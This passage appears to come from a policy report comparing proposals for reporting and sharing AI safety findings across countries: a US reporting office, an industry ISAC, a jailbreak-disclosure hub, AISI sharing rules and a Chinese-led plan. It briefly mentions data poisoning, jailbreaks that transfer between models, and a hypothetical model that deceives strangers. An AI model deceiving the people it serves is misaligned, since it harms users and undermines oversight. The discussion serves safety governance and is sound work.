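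They estimate that an office with 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports, and false alarms would be hard to avoid. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 reports concerned real emergencies, and the staff recognised nine of them but also raised the alarm over 5% of the rest. They would send out about 59 warnings, 50 of them false. These figures are illustrative, but when emergencies are rare, even careful staff will send mostly false alarms. Vague definitions would make this worse, because companies that fear punishment for failing to report something tend to report everything.

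The office would also be an obvious target for spies, since it would hold a list of the most dangerous things leading models could do. O'Brien and colleagues propose limiting the damage by collecting only what staff need to sort reports and by exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Foreign governments have the same worry about China's databases of software flaws.

The proposal would be of limited help to a foreign evaluator. It names AISI as a possible finder, so AISI could send a report to Washington. But it does not cover reporting systems in Britain and China, and it leaves the question of how the United States should share reports with allies to later research. It also builds on an order by President Joe Biden that made developers report some test results, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The clearinghouse Trump created in 2026 is for software flaws.

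*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), like the one banks use to warn each other about cyberattacks. Its members would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, four large data centre operators, and American security agencies including the NSA and the FBI. They would share information about ordinary cyber threats and about attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts a model's training data.

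AI developers already share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the government isn't involved and the developers lack firm legal protection. *AI Integrity* calls for a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that companies won't break competition law by warning each other about attacks. Without one, a company's lawyers may advise it to keep quiet. Experts in a study by Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second in importance, and the study ranked it sixth for value for money.

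An ISAC could be the fastest way to warn American developers, because its members would have secure contacts and legal cover in place before an incident. It would be a poor way to warn anyone else, since neither AISI nor any Chinese developer would be a member. Because intelligence agencies would be involved, the Chinese government would probably view the centre's messages with much the same suspicion as the US government views those from China's vulnerability database.

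Researchers outside these institutions also need protection. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules for testing them responsibly. Developers would promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A shared hub would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

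This would help a researcher in Shanghai, who may now have to break an American company's terms of service to test its model. But a working jailbreak sent to a dozen developers could leak from any of them. The hub could instead send every developer a description, and send the exact prompts only to those whose models turned out to be vulnerable. China's rules on software flaws might also stop a Chinese researcher from reporting to a hub abroad.

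### What allied institutes should share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell the rest of the international network. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, recommends that they share information unless it includes a company's secrets or could make models more capable or threaten national security if it leaked. They should keep such information from the network for now, though they might tell a trusted ally, and should decide unclear cases individually.

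The paper places definitions of an AI incident, testing standards and shared software in the first group, "No Brainers". Detailed test methods and the results for released models fall in a "Gray Area". The "High Trust" group covers information the institutes would normally withhold, including results for unreleased models and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

The strongest argument for this caution is that evaluators can lose access to models. Where no law makes companies cooperate, a company that sees its test results circulating among ten governments may stop supplying models. Evaluators would then find fewer dangers, and the network would have less to share. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI, which suggests that a home government may react the same way.

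However, the rule holds back some warnings when they would be most useful. If AISI learned before a model's release that it deceives strangers, Canada would normally hear only after Canadians had started using it. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and that later work should divide them. A short description of what a model did could have its own category, so that the institutes would share it much earlier than the prompts and transcripts.

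This proposal is also hard to reconcile with the escalation checks. If a model explains how to make a biological weapon, the checks call for immediate escalation, but the institutes should guard those prompts and answers most closely. A government that receives such a warning may have to act without seeing the evidence. It is more likely to do so if a second institute has repeated the test. Britain and the United States can repeat each other's tests, but most members of the network can't get access to the model.

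### A Chinese-led plan and a common form

Chinese researchers have started to describe a procedure of their own. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, released *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) in November. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference.

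The report's contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, along with some European experts, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models CAISI has tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't contribute either. The report includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent any country's position. It is therefore better evidence of what well-connected Chinese researchers and companies consider reasonable than of what Beijing would sign.

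An assessment based on public information up to 31 August 2026 examined how well 24 countries had prepared for risks from advanced AI. More than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Because the assessment relies on public information, it could miss a private channel that works well or count a publicly announced one that nobody uses.

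The World Internet Conference suggests specialist contact points in each country, with agreed criteria for escalating an incident and deadlines for responding. Countries would share reports of near misses, settle in advance which information stays confidential, and hold joint exercises like the one the World Health Organization ran for health officials in April 2026. The conference also suggests releasing open models in stages, depending on how capable they are and how easily people could misuse them. Z.ai did something similar when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

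The World Internet Conference recommends that the reports draw on a common format from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies to which China doesn't belong. The format, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria, and countries can adapt it to their own laws. The World Internet Conference would have each report describe at least the incident, the systems involved, and the type and severity of the harm. It is encouraging that a Chinese-led group is willing to start from a Western format.

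A shared form would spare officials from translating one country's categories into another's during an emergency. Each country would still decide whether to send it, to whom and how fast. The OECD separates an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could. Most of what evaluators find are hazards, so a system that collected only incidents would miss them. If two countries score severity differently, as happened when the escalation checks were applied to the Grok images, a completed form could hide the disagreement.

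The Chinese-led plan is vague on the hardest points. It proposes deadlines but doesn't say how many hours they would allow, or which Chinese office would respond. It also leaves out military AI, which a government would most want to ask about if an unexplained agent appeared in its networks. Still, the plan calls for contact points, clear criteria and exercises, and American researchers have proposed much the same for the channel that the United States and China agreed on in September.

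### Warning a rival

The four proposals that deal most directly with sharing differ most in how they treat a rival state.

| Proposal | Who receives a finding | What triggers a warning | How fast | What stays secret | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues | Left open | The eight checks | No deadline in the checks | Companies could share trends without their private data | No special rule |
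| O'Brien and colleagues | A US office, then defenders | A dangerous ability | Deadlines for Congress to set | Model design, training data and methods | Possible attackers to prepare for |
| Thurnherr | Institutes in the network | Two questions about the risks of sharing | Usually after release | Company secrets and results for unreleased models | A danger if information leaks |
| World Internet Conference | Contact points in each country | Criteria that countries would agree on | Deadlines that countries would agree on | Countries would settle this in advance | Partners with different systems |

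A single rule for rivals may not work, because a rival can be a victim that needs to know at once, a home government that could stop a dangerous release, or the attacker. For example, when hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, a technical warning to Beijing could have shown the hackers how Anthropic caught them. The escalation checks are the same for these situations, so they need a further step in which the sender decides whether the recipient is likely to help.

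A government could also use any of these procedures for propaganda. It could escalate every fault in a rival's models, discard similar faults in its own, and announce the totals. The checks make this easier than it should be, because Gomez and colleagues deliberately let countries choose their own thresholds. A government could also quote the word "escalate" in a press release. The US commerce secretary has already used CAISI's first DeepSeek report to promote American AI.

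Aviation has a partial answer. Under international rules, air crash investigators try to prevent future crashes and leave blame and liability to others. Gomez and colleagues base their alerts on this approach. For AI, a government could agree to send a private warning first, leave out comparisons between countries' products, and wait a few days before publishing unless people were in immediate danger. Its warnings would be more convincing if it also sent them about its own companies' models.

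Airlines and aircraft makers accept this system partly because every country's planes use the same skies and investigators can examine the wreckage. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, so a Chinese official who received an alert about Mythos 5.1 couldn't check it without help from Anthropic or the American government.
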